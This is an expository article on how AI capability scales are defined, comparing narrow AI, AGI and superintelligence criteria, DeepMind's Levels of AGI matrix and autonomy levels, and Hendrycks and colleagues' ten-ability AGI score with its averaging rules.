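# Levels of AI Capability and the Criterion for Superintelligence

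## What a scale of AI capability has to specify

A capability scale sorts artificial intelligence (AI) systems into ordered levels, or scores them, by what they can do. The most familiar one has three levels. Narrow AI, the lowest, performs well in one or a few domains, as a chess program does. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds human ability at nearly all of them.

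Researchers, companies and legislators use this ladder but disagree about where today's systems stand on it. When OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Some of this disagreement is about the systems, but much of it comes from definitions that omit something needed to judge whether a system qualifies.

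### Where the three terms came from

The highest level of AI capability has the oldest name. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, 2025). In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

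The term "narrow AI" seems to come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked it up from one of Kurzweil's books, and gave IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Kurzweil's contrasting term was "strong AI". Goertzel recalls two objections to it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which is an odd name for a program that plays chess as well as Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. So when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing around 2002, Goertzel emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

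Goertzel learned only later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations.

Nobody designed these names as a single scale, and they do not quite form one. AGI differs from narrow AI in generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, while superintelligence differs from AGI in performance, or how well the system handles them. Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Neither has an obvious place on the scale. Later schemes, such as the Levels of AGI matrix, put generality and performance on separate axes.

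### Models, agents and benchmarks

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. A large language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word of a text, and in the process learns enough to answer questions and write code. An agent is a system that acts over many steps. Today it is usually a model plus software that lets the model issue commands, read the results and decide what to do next, so the same model can make a strong agent with some software and a weak one with other software. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

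*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) puts this formally. An agent is a policy π, a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives probabilities for its next action. Each task τ yields a score s_τ(π) between 0 and 1, under a stated budget of computing time, calls or human help. The overall score is the average

S(π) = E[s_τ(π)], with τ drawn from a distribution μ,

where μ fixes how often each kind of task comes up. There are no people in this formula. It contains tasks and a budget, and anyone who wants to read "human-level" off the result has to add a group of humans and say how far the system must get relative to them. That makes four choices.

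### The four choices

A scale of AI capability must first specify its tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of AGI is neither true nor false until someone names the family of tasks, their distribution, the measure of performance and the resources. Definitions of AGI use very different tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in METR's briefing *AGI*, refers to "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tests core cognitive abilities and deliberately excludes specialised economic know-how and motor skills, so a system could meet either standard and fail the other.

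How the scores are combined matters as much as which tasks are in the set. A system that scores 1 on 90 percent of tasks and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.9. Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, which is the highest score the system reaches on all but a permitted fraction of tasks. This system gets 1 if the permitted fraction is 10 percent, but 0 if it is 5 percent.

Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small shifts in the tasks can make a system lose its AGI status by moving it onto tasks where its performance collapses. How worrying this is depends on the kind of shift. Replacing 1 percent of the tasks can change an average score by at most 0.01, which matters only for a system near the threshold. Rewording every task slightly is also a small shift in one sense, but it could lower the average far more if the system relies on the wording.

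The comparison group is the set of people a system has to match or beat. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that benchmark makers tend to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators, and then call the result "human-level". They propose using the whole world population as the reference. If a fraction p of the world's people would answer a question correctly, its difficulty level is −log_B(p), where B is a base they estimate for each ability. With a base of 10, a question that one person in a hundred would get right is at level 2. If a researcher used a sample of graduate students to represent the world population, and half of them got the same question right, it would be at about level 0.3.

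Nobody has tested the whole world population, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to extrapolate from the people who took a test to everyone else, given both groups' demographics. They checked the method by predicting full-sample results from subgroups, and the best versions had low errors. This is decent evidence that the method works for the populations in the data, but weaker evidence that it works for people whom none of these tests reached.

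Other choices of comparison group are simpler. *A Definition of AGI* uses the abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, and explicitly not their combined knowledge. Bostrom uses the best human brains in each field.

A scale must also specify the margin by which the system must exceed that group. One definition common in expert surveys, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reproduces, requires systems that do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human", so the margin is zero. Good's "far surpass" and Bostrom's "much smarter" require more, but neither gives a number. Counting the people a system beats doesn't measure the margin, because a program that wins 51 of 100 games against the world champion and one that wins all 100 have both outperformed everybody. It can also be unclear what the margin should measure. Goertzel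 told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster, which puts it far ahead of him, but only if speed counts.

Finally, a scale has to specify resources, meaning the time, tools and money that each side may use. These can reverse a test's result, though people often treat them as details. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full one. The two were level at a quarter of the limit, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports a similar crossing on scientific coding tasks. After ten minutes Astra had solved 49.6 percent and Fable 25.9 percent, and Fable went ahead at about 31 minutes. These figures come from hour-long runs examined afterwards, so the agents were not working to a ten-minute deadline. Fable finished ahead,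 with 67.1 percent against 63.1, but it cost an estimated $7.90 per task against Astra's $3.56, so which agent is more capable depends on the time and money allowed.

Whether a model outperforms people can also depend on how long they have to work. *PaperBench* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1, now an old model, with eight people who held or were studying for PhDs in machine learning. The model was ahead in the early hours of replicating a research paper, but the humans overtook it after 24 hours.

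A newer difficulty is deciding which tools the human participants may use, because skilled people now work with AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), whose tasks involve building AI agents, the human participants had a soft limit of four hours and could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent they were compared with, also built on Opus 4.8, trailed the stronger of two human attempts on most tasks. The experts in *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, had the same computing budget, clock time and AI coder as the systems they were compared with, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Both arrangements are defensible, since *TasteVal* isolates human judgement and *AppSci-Bench* comes closer to what an employer would get by hiring someone. But they are different comparison groups, and the term "human baseline" covers both. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025),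 a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, requires evaluators who use a human baseline to state how much time people had and what resources they could use.

### One pair of systems under different settings

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists it among systems that outperform all humans at their one task. An imaginary chatbot, by comparison, matches a typical adult across ordinary desk work but trails the specialists in each field and cannot predict protein structures unaided. A first scale for comparing the two could use structure prediction as the only task, specialist biologists as the comparison group, and a margin of zero, with no outside software allowed for anyone.

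| Setting | AlphaFold | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Superhuman | Below human level |
| Resources: the chatbot may run outside software | Superhuman | Superhuman |
| Resources: the biologists may run it too | Level with humans | Level with humans |
| Tasks: all desk work, against specialists in each field, with outside software barred again | Narrow AI | General, but below human level |
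| Comparison group: a typical adult instead | Narrow AI | AGI |
| Margin: far beyond that adult | Narrow AI | Falls short |

Neither system changes from row to row. The second row is fairly realistic, since today's language models do call other programs to make up for their weaknesses. The third row seems to me the hardest to reconcile with the word "superhuman", because AlphaFold has no lead over biologists who can run it themselves.

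### What people want the scales for

Forecasters want an event whose date they can predict, and they need to agree afterwards on whether it happened. People who compare systems want gradations fine enough to separate two models released in the same month. Regulators want a threshold that determines which duties apply to a developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions, similarly distinguishes between defining AI to build it, to study its effects or to regulate it, and does not look for one correct definition.

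One definition probably cannot do all of this. Some definitions of AGI are economic. METR mentions growth of 10 percent in world GDP, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A forecaster can look up a growth figure, but it is of little use to a regulator, who would learn that a system had met the definition only after it had spread through the economy. It also does not help someone choose between two models.

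The Institute for Law & AI cites the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's criteria for legal definitions, which include precision and flexibility, two requirements that conflict. For example, in the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers" with a precise threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second, but officials had to update it six times within a decade as ordinary computers got faster.

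### What a system can do, and whether it can change that

All four choices concern what a system can do when tested. Whether it can change its own abilities is a separate question. Majumdar's notation separates the two. An agent has an internal state θ, an update rule computes the next state from θ and new data, and A_t is the agent after t updates. A test score applies to one A_t, so two systems can have the same score even if one changes only when its developers retrain it and the other can rewrite and test parts of its own code.

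An answer to one question also doesn't settle the other. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts "self-improving AI" at level 2 and "full AGI" at level 4. Level 2 requires, among other things, a week of continuous improvement in at least one domain, while level 4 requires parity with human professionals across all families of tasks. The educational site AISafety.info likewise describes "seed AI" as a system good enough at AI programming to start improving itself, which could end in superintelligence. It says such a system might not qualify as AGI at first.

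Other writers merge the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* includes recursive self-improvement among the common definitions of AGI. Under that definition, AGI means systems that can automate nearly all of AI research and so speed up further gains. If one forecaster uses this definition and another uses "as good as a typical human in most professions", their dates for AGI will refer to different events.

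## Grading by depth and breadth: the Levels of AGI

The Levels of AGI matrix rates performance and generality separately, so a chess program and an early chatbot each have a place on it. Its designers at Google DeepMind included Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) set out the matrix and the principles behind it in *Position*, a paper first posted in 2023 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML.

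### Six principles

Morris and colleagues started from nine existing definitions of AGI, or of something close to it, and looked for the strengths and weaknesses of each. They concluded that a good definition should follow six principles:

1. Judge what a system can do, and ignore how it does it. An AGI need not think like a person or be conscious.
2. Require both generality and performance.
3. Count cognitive tasks but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, are essential.
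4. Judge potential. A system that has shown it can do the work qualifies even if nobody deploys it.
5. Test on realistic tasks that people value, and not only for economic reasons.
6. Describe a path with several stages instead of a single finishing line.

Most of these principles exclude some well-known definition. The first excludes Searle's "strong AI", because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. It also excludes Gubrud's comparison with the complexity of the brain. The second is a reply to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGIs because they could attempt many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues answer that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet good enough at those tasks for its breadth to count. The third excludes Gary Marcus's proposal that an AGI should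 be able to cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which would require a robot. The fourth is a problem for any definition based on jobs replaced, since laws or customs can prevent a capable system from being used.

### The matrix

The matrix has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. Its percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system at the 90th percentile in English writing writes better than 90 percent of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Only level 1 uses unskilled people as the comparison. "Levels of AGI" describes its examples, which reflect judgements made in 2023, as approximate.

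| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator, compiler | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; language models on short essays and simple code | None yet |
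| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100 percent of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence; none yet |

A narrow system has to reach the threshold on one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system has to reach it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. This is why the chatbots of 2023 appear at level 2 in the narrow column but at level 1 in the general column. They wrote short essays about as well as a competent adult but were unreliable at mathematics and getting facts right.

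Morris and colleagues also place other definitions of AGI in the general column. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at level 1, Legg's (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do) at level 2, and OpenAI's, which is based on economically valuable work, at level 4.

Some of the narrow placements are hard to derive from the definitions. A calculator outperforms every human at arithmetic, yet it is at level 0 because that level is for systems that are not AI, however well they perform. This fits badly with the principle of ignoring how a system works. DALL-E 2 is at level 3 on the grounds that its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people cannot draw well, and the paper's rule is to compare systems with people who can.

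Deep Blue's placement is even odder. It beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it is ranked a level below Stockfish. This is probably because Kasparov won one of their six games and drew three, whereas no human now expects to beat Stockfish. If so, "Levels of AGI" also takes account of margin and reliability, which a percentile doesn't measure.

DALL-E 2 raises another difficulty. Morris and colleagues say that a system at the Expert level in theory may be only Competent in practice, since most users don't know how to prompt it well. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance rather than ideal performance. That follows from the fifth principle but is in tension with the fourth, under which a demonstration of potential is enough. A tester would have to decide whether an expert or an ordinary user should write the prompts, and that choice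 could change a system's rating by a level.

### How many tasks are "most"

A general system's level depends on what counts as "most" tasks, and Morris and colleagues do not give a number. Suppose a system scores at these percentiles among skilled adults on ten tasks: competition mathematics 100, coding 99, translation 99, legal research 95, essay writing 93, medical diagnosis 91, bookkeeping 72, project planning 55, learning an unfamiliar game 35, and knowing when to ask for help 20. Suppose also that it does at least as well as an unskilled person on the last two.

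If "most" tasks means at least a share q of n tasks, a system's level is determined by its k-th highest score, where k is q × n, rounded up if necessary.

| Tasks required | Deciding score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 91 (medical diagnosis) | 3: Expert AGI |
| 7 of 10 | 72 (bookkeeping) | 2: Competent AGI |
| 8 of 10 | 55 (project planning) | 2: Competent AGI |
| 9 of 10 | 35 (learning a game) | 1: Emerging AGI |
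| 10 of 10 | 20 (asking for help) | 1: Emerging AGI |

Morris and colleagues hesitate to set the percentage of tasks on which a system must reach a level to be rated at it, though they mention 90 percent as an example. They expect the right figure to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since individual people are also inconsistent across tasks and we still call them generally intelligent. Under a 90 percent rule, this system would be at level 1 alongside the ChatGPT of 2023, although its average percentile is about 76. Raising its six best scores to 100 would leave it at level 1, while raising its game-learning score from 35 to 50 would make it a Competent AGI.

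The level also depends on how testers count tasks. If they split coding into eleven tasks (debugging, writing database queries and so on) and the system is at the 99th percentile on each, the list grows to twenty tasks, and the system is above the median on eighteen. That is 90 percent, so the system now counts as a Competent AGI even though it hasn't changed. A definition of "most" would therefore need rules for what counts as one task, or weights for the tasks.

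Morris and colleagues also leave open whether a system must always pass certain tasks, such as the metacognitive ones, to count as general. In the example, the two weakest scores are both on metacognitive tasks, so requiring the system to reach the median on those tasks would keep it at level 1 whatever share the testers chose.

A later DeepMind paper, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), seems to take a stricter view. It describes a system's level of AGI as a floor of general capability, with spikes of greater ability above it. Taken literally, a floor is the lowest score, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. Morris and colleagues probably mean something looser, but the same system can get different levels depending on whether the criterion is its "floor" or "most tasks".

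### Where the systems of 2026 stand

*Position*, revised in September 2025, now calls level 4 "Exceptional" instead of "Virtuoso" but keeps the 2023 placements in its table. For current systems, the best guide is what members of the group behind the paper have written or said since.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report co-authored by Legg, uses "AGI" to mean the matrix's Competent AGI. It describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough", which by elimination leaves them at level 1.

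Legg took the same position publicly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed. Legg called this premature, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of a Financial Times story. That month, Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis introduced the DeepMind Institute with the words "As we near AGI".

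Legg also said that Astra did not seem to meet OpenAI's own definition of AGI. That doesn't settle whether Astra is a Competent AGI, which is level 2 in the matrix. He and his co-authors had matched his own definition to level 2 and OpenAI's to level 4, so a system could fall short of OpenAI's definition and still be at level 2 or 3. But his broader statement that it is too early to declare AGI suggests that he thinks Astra is not a Competent AGI.

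If DeepMind's researchers are right, level 1 now covers a very wide range of ability. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements by AI systems, including constructing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and porting a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks. The matrix gives such systems the same general level as Llama 2. This is consistent with its rules, because a system can improve enormously at what it already does well without its weak tasks reaching the median. But it means the level shows almost nothing about how much AI has changed since 2023. Morris and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in *Position*, recommending that developers publish the mixture of levels a model reaches on different tasks.

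### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues use a separate scale, also from 0 to 5, for how much a system does without a person. For each level on this scale, they suggest what capability would probably make it workable.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
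| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a human calls on it | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does sub-tasks | Using AI to advance research on protein folding | Expert AGI |
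| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that needs no supervision | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

"Levels of AGI" separates capability from autonomy because a more capable model makes greater autonomy possible but doesn't require it. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a learner will need to take a driving test in one that doesn't. People may also give a very capable model little autonomy because the task is dangerous or because they want to practise a skill themselves. Risk depends on both capability and autonomy. The paper gives over-trust as an example of a risk at the consultant level, and associates full autonomy with misalignment and the concentration of power.

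The predictions in the last column have held up less well than the distinction. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" predicted that full autonomy would probably need an Exceptional AGI. By DeepMind's account no Competent AGI exists yet, but AI has already found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them, which Genewein and colleagues describe as autonomous work. One defense of the prediction is that the paper expects an autonomous agent to act as its users intend without continuous oversight and to know when to consult them, which is much harder than working alone for a long time. Still, developers are clearly letting systems run unattended before those systems reach general competence.

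*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that these levels describe how people choose to deploy a system, not the system's own capacity for self-direction. This is true, and Morris and colleagues would probably agree, since they set out to describe styles of interaction between humans and AI. But their framework has no scale for a system's ability to change its own methods. The closest thing is learning new skills, which they count as a metacognitive task and say may speed up progress to the next level.

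### The ceiling

A system with score x is at percentile 100 × F(x), where F(x) is the fraction of the comparison group that scores below x. Once x passes the best human score, F(x) stays at 1 however much the system improves.

The matrix puts the two chess programs at level 5, AlphaZero and Stockfish, in the same cell, which hides a difference in strength that games between them can measure. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6.

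It can also be hard to tell whether a system has reached the top level. If a fraction f of skilled adults can beat it, the chance that a random sample of n skilled adults includes none of them is (1 − f)^n. For a system that beats exactly 99 percent of skilled adults and a sample of 100, that chance is 0.37, so more than a third of such samples would make a level 4 system look superhuman. Chess avoids this problem by testing systems against the world champion, but project planning has no world ranking to identify the best person.

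*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's follow-up on measurement, faces the same problem. It considers requiring a system to match the best score in a human sample, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Its example of a very strong system therefore uses the 99th percentile. It adds that even this would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.

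An obvious fix is to measure how far a system scores above the average person instead of counting the people it beats. The 2026 paper on jaggedness by Morris and colleagues does this with a z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out human scores are. A z-score can keep rising after a system has beaten everyone. But the paper caps it at a limit such as 3, which it admits creates a "somewhat arbitrary ceiling", to stop a few extreme strengths from dominating the profile and to avoid infinite values on tasks that humans cannot do.

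The test can also impose a ceiling. In their example, human contestants on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 14.25, a z-score of 2.29. A perfect score would give a z-score of 2.50, so no system could reach the clipping limit on this test. Harder questions would help, but if no human can answer any of them, the standard deviation of the human scores is zero and the z-score is undefined.

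The ceiling matters more for superintelligence than for chess programs because the whole definition of superintelligence rests on it. Good and Bostrom both required a large margin over humans, but in the matrix a system that narrowly beats the best person at most tasks is already an artificial superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues raise the threshold by comparing superintelligence with large groups of experts instead of individuals, but a percentile or pass mark based on groups would still not measure how far a system exceeds it.

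Morris and colleagues add in *Position* that a superhuman system may have abilities no human has, such as communicating with animals. A percentile can't show how well a system does such a task, because any system that could do it even badly would outperform every human.

### A scale without a test

Nobody can yet use the Levels of AGI as a test. Morris and colleagues say they deliberately give no task list or pass mark. They consider benchmark design immensely complex and think it should involve many institutions and disciplines, so they offer an ontology that describes what to measure. Others still have to build the benchmarks. They want a "living" benchmark that keeps gaining new tasks, including open-ended ones that may need human judgement to score.

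Under their proposal, denying a level is easier than awarding it. To show that a system is not an AGI at some level, a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do well enough. To award the level, testers would keep adding tasks until any remaining failures were too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. The framework also leaves open who decides when that point has come.

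One does have to decide what to measure before measuring it, but some of the open questions concern the ontology itself. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in a 2025 paper summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object that the matrix classes systems only as narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of generality instead. The objection seems right to me, because a system competent at a third of all cognitive tasks would fit neither category, however good the benchmark.

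*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also criticizes the framework for having no formal procedure for revising its levels or its choice of benchmarks, both of which remain tied to the company that wrote it. The paper does not treat this as evidence that DeepMind rated anyone's systems strategically. But when Legg judges a competitor's model, neither company can appeal to an independent test.

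Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind have started on the missing tests. They propose private test questions, outside auditors and human baselines for ten mental faculties. They say existing benchmarks are insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Position* requires learning and metacognition for generality, so ratings in the general column depend on tests that are still largely missing.

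The matrix compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues also want to change the comparison group to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The change may make little difference for reading comprehension, but it makes a large one for programming, because most people who finish secondary school cannot program. A model that writes simple working scripts could be well above the median of the new group but near the bottom of the old one.

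## Scoring a profile of separate abilities

Placing a system in the Levels of AGI matrix requires deciding how many tasks count as "most". *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, instead tests two models on a fixed list of ten abilities and adds up each model's scores. It defines an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, which corresponds to a score of 100 percent.

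### Ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of mental testing. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and scores within some groups of tests correlate especially strongly. Psychologists find these groups with a statistical method called factor analysis and infer that a shared ability lies behind each one. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as associative memory, at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this model, at least implicitly.

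Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, combined Carroll's version of the theory with Cattell and Horn's and listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities and based their ten on the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
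|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
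| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability divides into narrower ones with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation.

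Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but provide no official set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, so the definition remains usable after models master a particular benchmark. But this also means two graders can give the same model different scores.

The two totals are out of date. In August 2026 the official page of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published score for any model released in 2026. Newer models would surely do better on some rows of the table. For instance, *A Definition of AGI* counts the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of on-the-spot reasoning. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, an agent explores an unfamiliar environment without instructions and must work out the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18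 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

The gap between Astra's two scores is relevant to long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the lack of this ability perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, since a model without it has to relearn the context in every conversation. Developers work around this by giving the model a very long text to read each time, or by letting it search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

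By contrast, the first principle of the Levels of AGI is to ignore how a system works, so an agent that keeps notes in a file and can tell a user what they discussed yesterday has done the task. A grader who accepts the notes could give the agent several points that a grader who tests the model alone would not.

### Choosing the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to favour breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Some consequences look accidental. Planning counts for one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. McGrew's list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while *A Definition of AGI* treats them as two. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57 percent to 61.

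*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but uses very different weights. It keeps five domains, with half the weight on sensorimotor ability and the other half divided among quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A chatbot with no sensorimotor ability could therefore score at most 50 percent. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, but unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they treat metacognition as a separate one.

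*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with taking its structure from a theory that the definition's proponents cannot revise, but classes the weights, the memory conditions and the rule for combining scores as discretionary. Even this limited credit is slightly generous, because one of those proponents, McGrew, is also one of the theory's main architects.

Equal weighting also caps each ability at 10 points. GPT-5 already has all 10 for mathematics, so a newer system would gain no points for the proof about fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues list among AI's achievements. The score therefore cannot express superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define separately, following Bostrom. They also define "Recursive AI", which carries out all of AI research and development without human input, and say it could arrive before or after AGI. None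 of the ten abilities covers this, although *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* includes self-revision among its ten axes.

### Averaging rules

The total is the arithmetic mean of ten percentages. For a system with 80 percent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, the mean is (9 × 80 + 0) / 10 = 72 percent. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so this system gets zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats both rules as cases of one formula:

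M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s_1 to s_n are the scores. The result is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. Lowering p reduces how much a high score can make up for a low one.

| Scores on ten abilities | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Lowest |
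|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 on all ten | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 80 on nine, 10 on one | 73 | 65 | 47 | 10 |
| 80 on nine, 1 on one | 72 | 52 | 9 | 1 |
| 80 on nine, 0 on one | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean suits people who can choose which tasks to give a model. For example, a firm that uses a model only to translate documents is little affected by the model's inability to form long-term memories. The mean is also convenient for tracking progress, because a gain in any ability raises it.

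The geometric mean makes more sense than the arithmetic mean for a job that needs every ability. Suppose a job has ten steps, one for each ability, and each score is the percentage chance of completing that step. The chance of finishing the job is the product of those ten chances, which ranks systems in the same order as the geometric mean. A system that scores 72 on everything would finish 3.7 percent of the time. One with nine scores of 80 and one of 10 would finish 1.3 percent of the time, although its arithmetic mean is higher.

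Anyone deciding whether to leave a system unsupervised should probably look at its lowest score among the abilities the job requires. For dangerous uses, the highest score matters most. Hendrycks and colleagues define a "Pandemic AI" that can engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and they think it too could arrive before AGI. Every rule in the table would understate that ability by combining it with the system's weaknesses.

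Fourati proposes averaging M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24 percent on this measure, compared with 58 percent on the arithmetic mean, and GPT-4 scores 7 percent, compared with 27. Fourati's 58 percent for GPT-5 is one point above the published 57.

These results depend heavily on the value substituted for zero scores. If any score is zero, M_p is zero whenever p is zero or less, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16 percent. If the replacement were 1 percent of full marks, the geometric mean would be 39 percent and Fourati's combined measure about 36 percent. No realistic memory test could support the choice of one millionth, because distinguishing a score that low from zero would take roughly a million questions.

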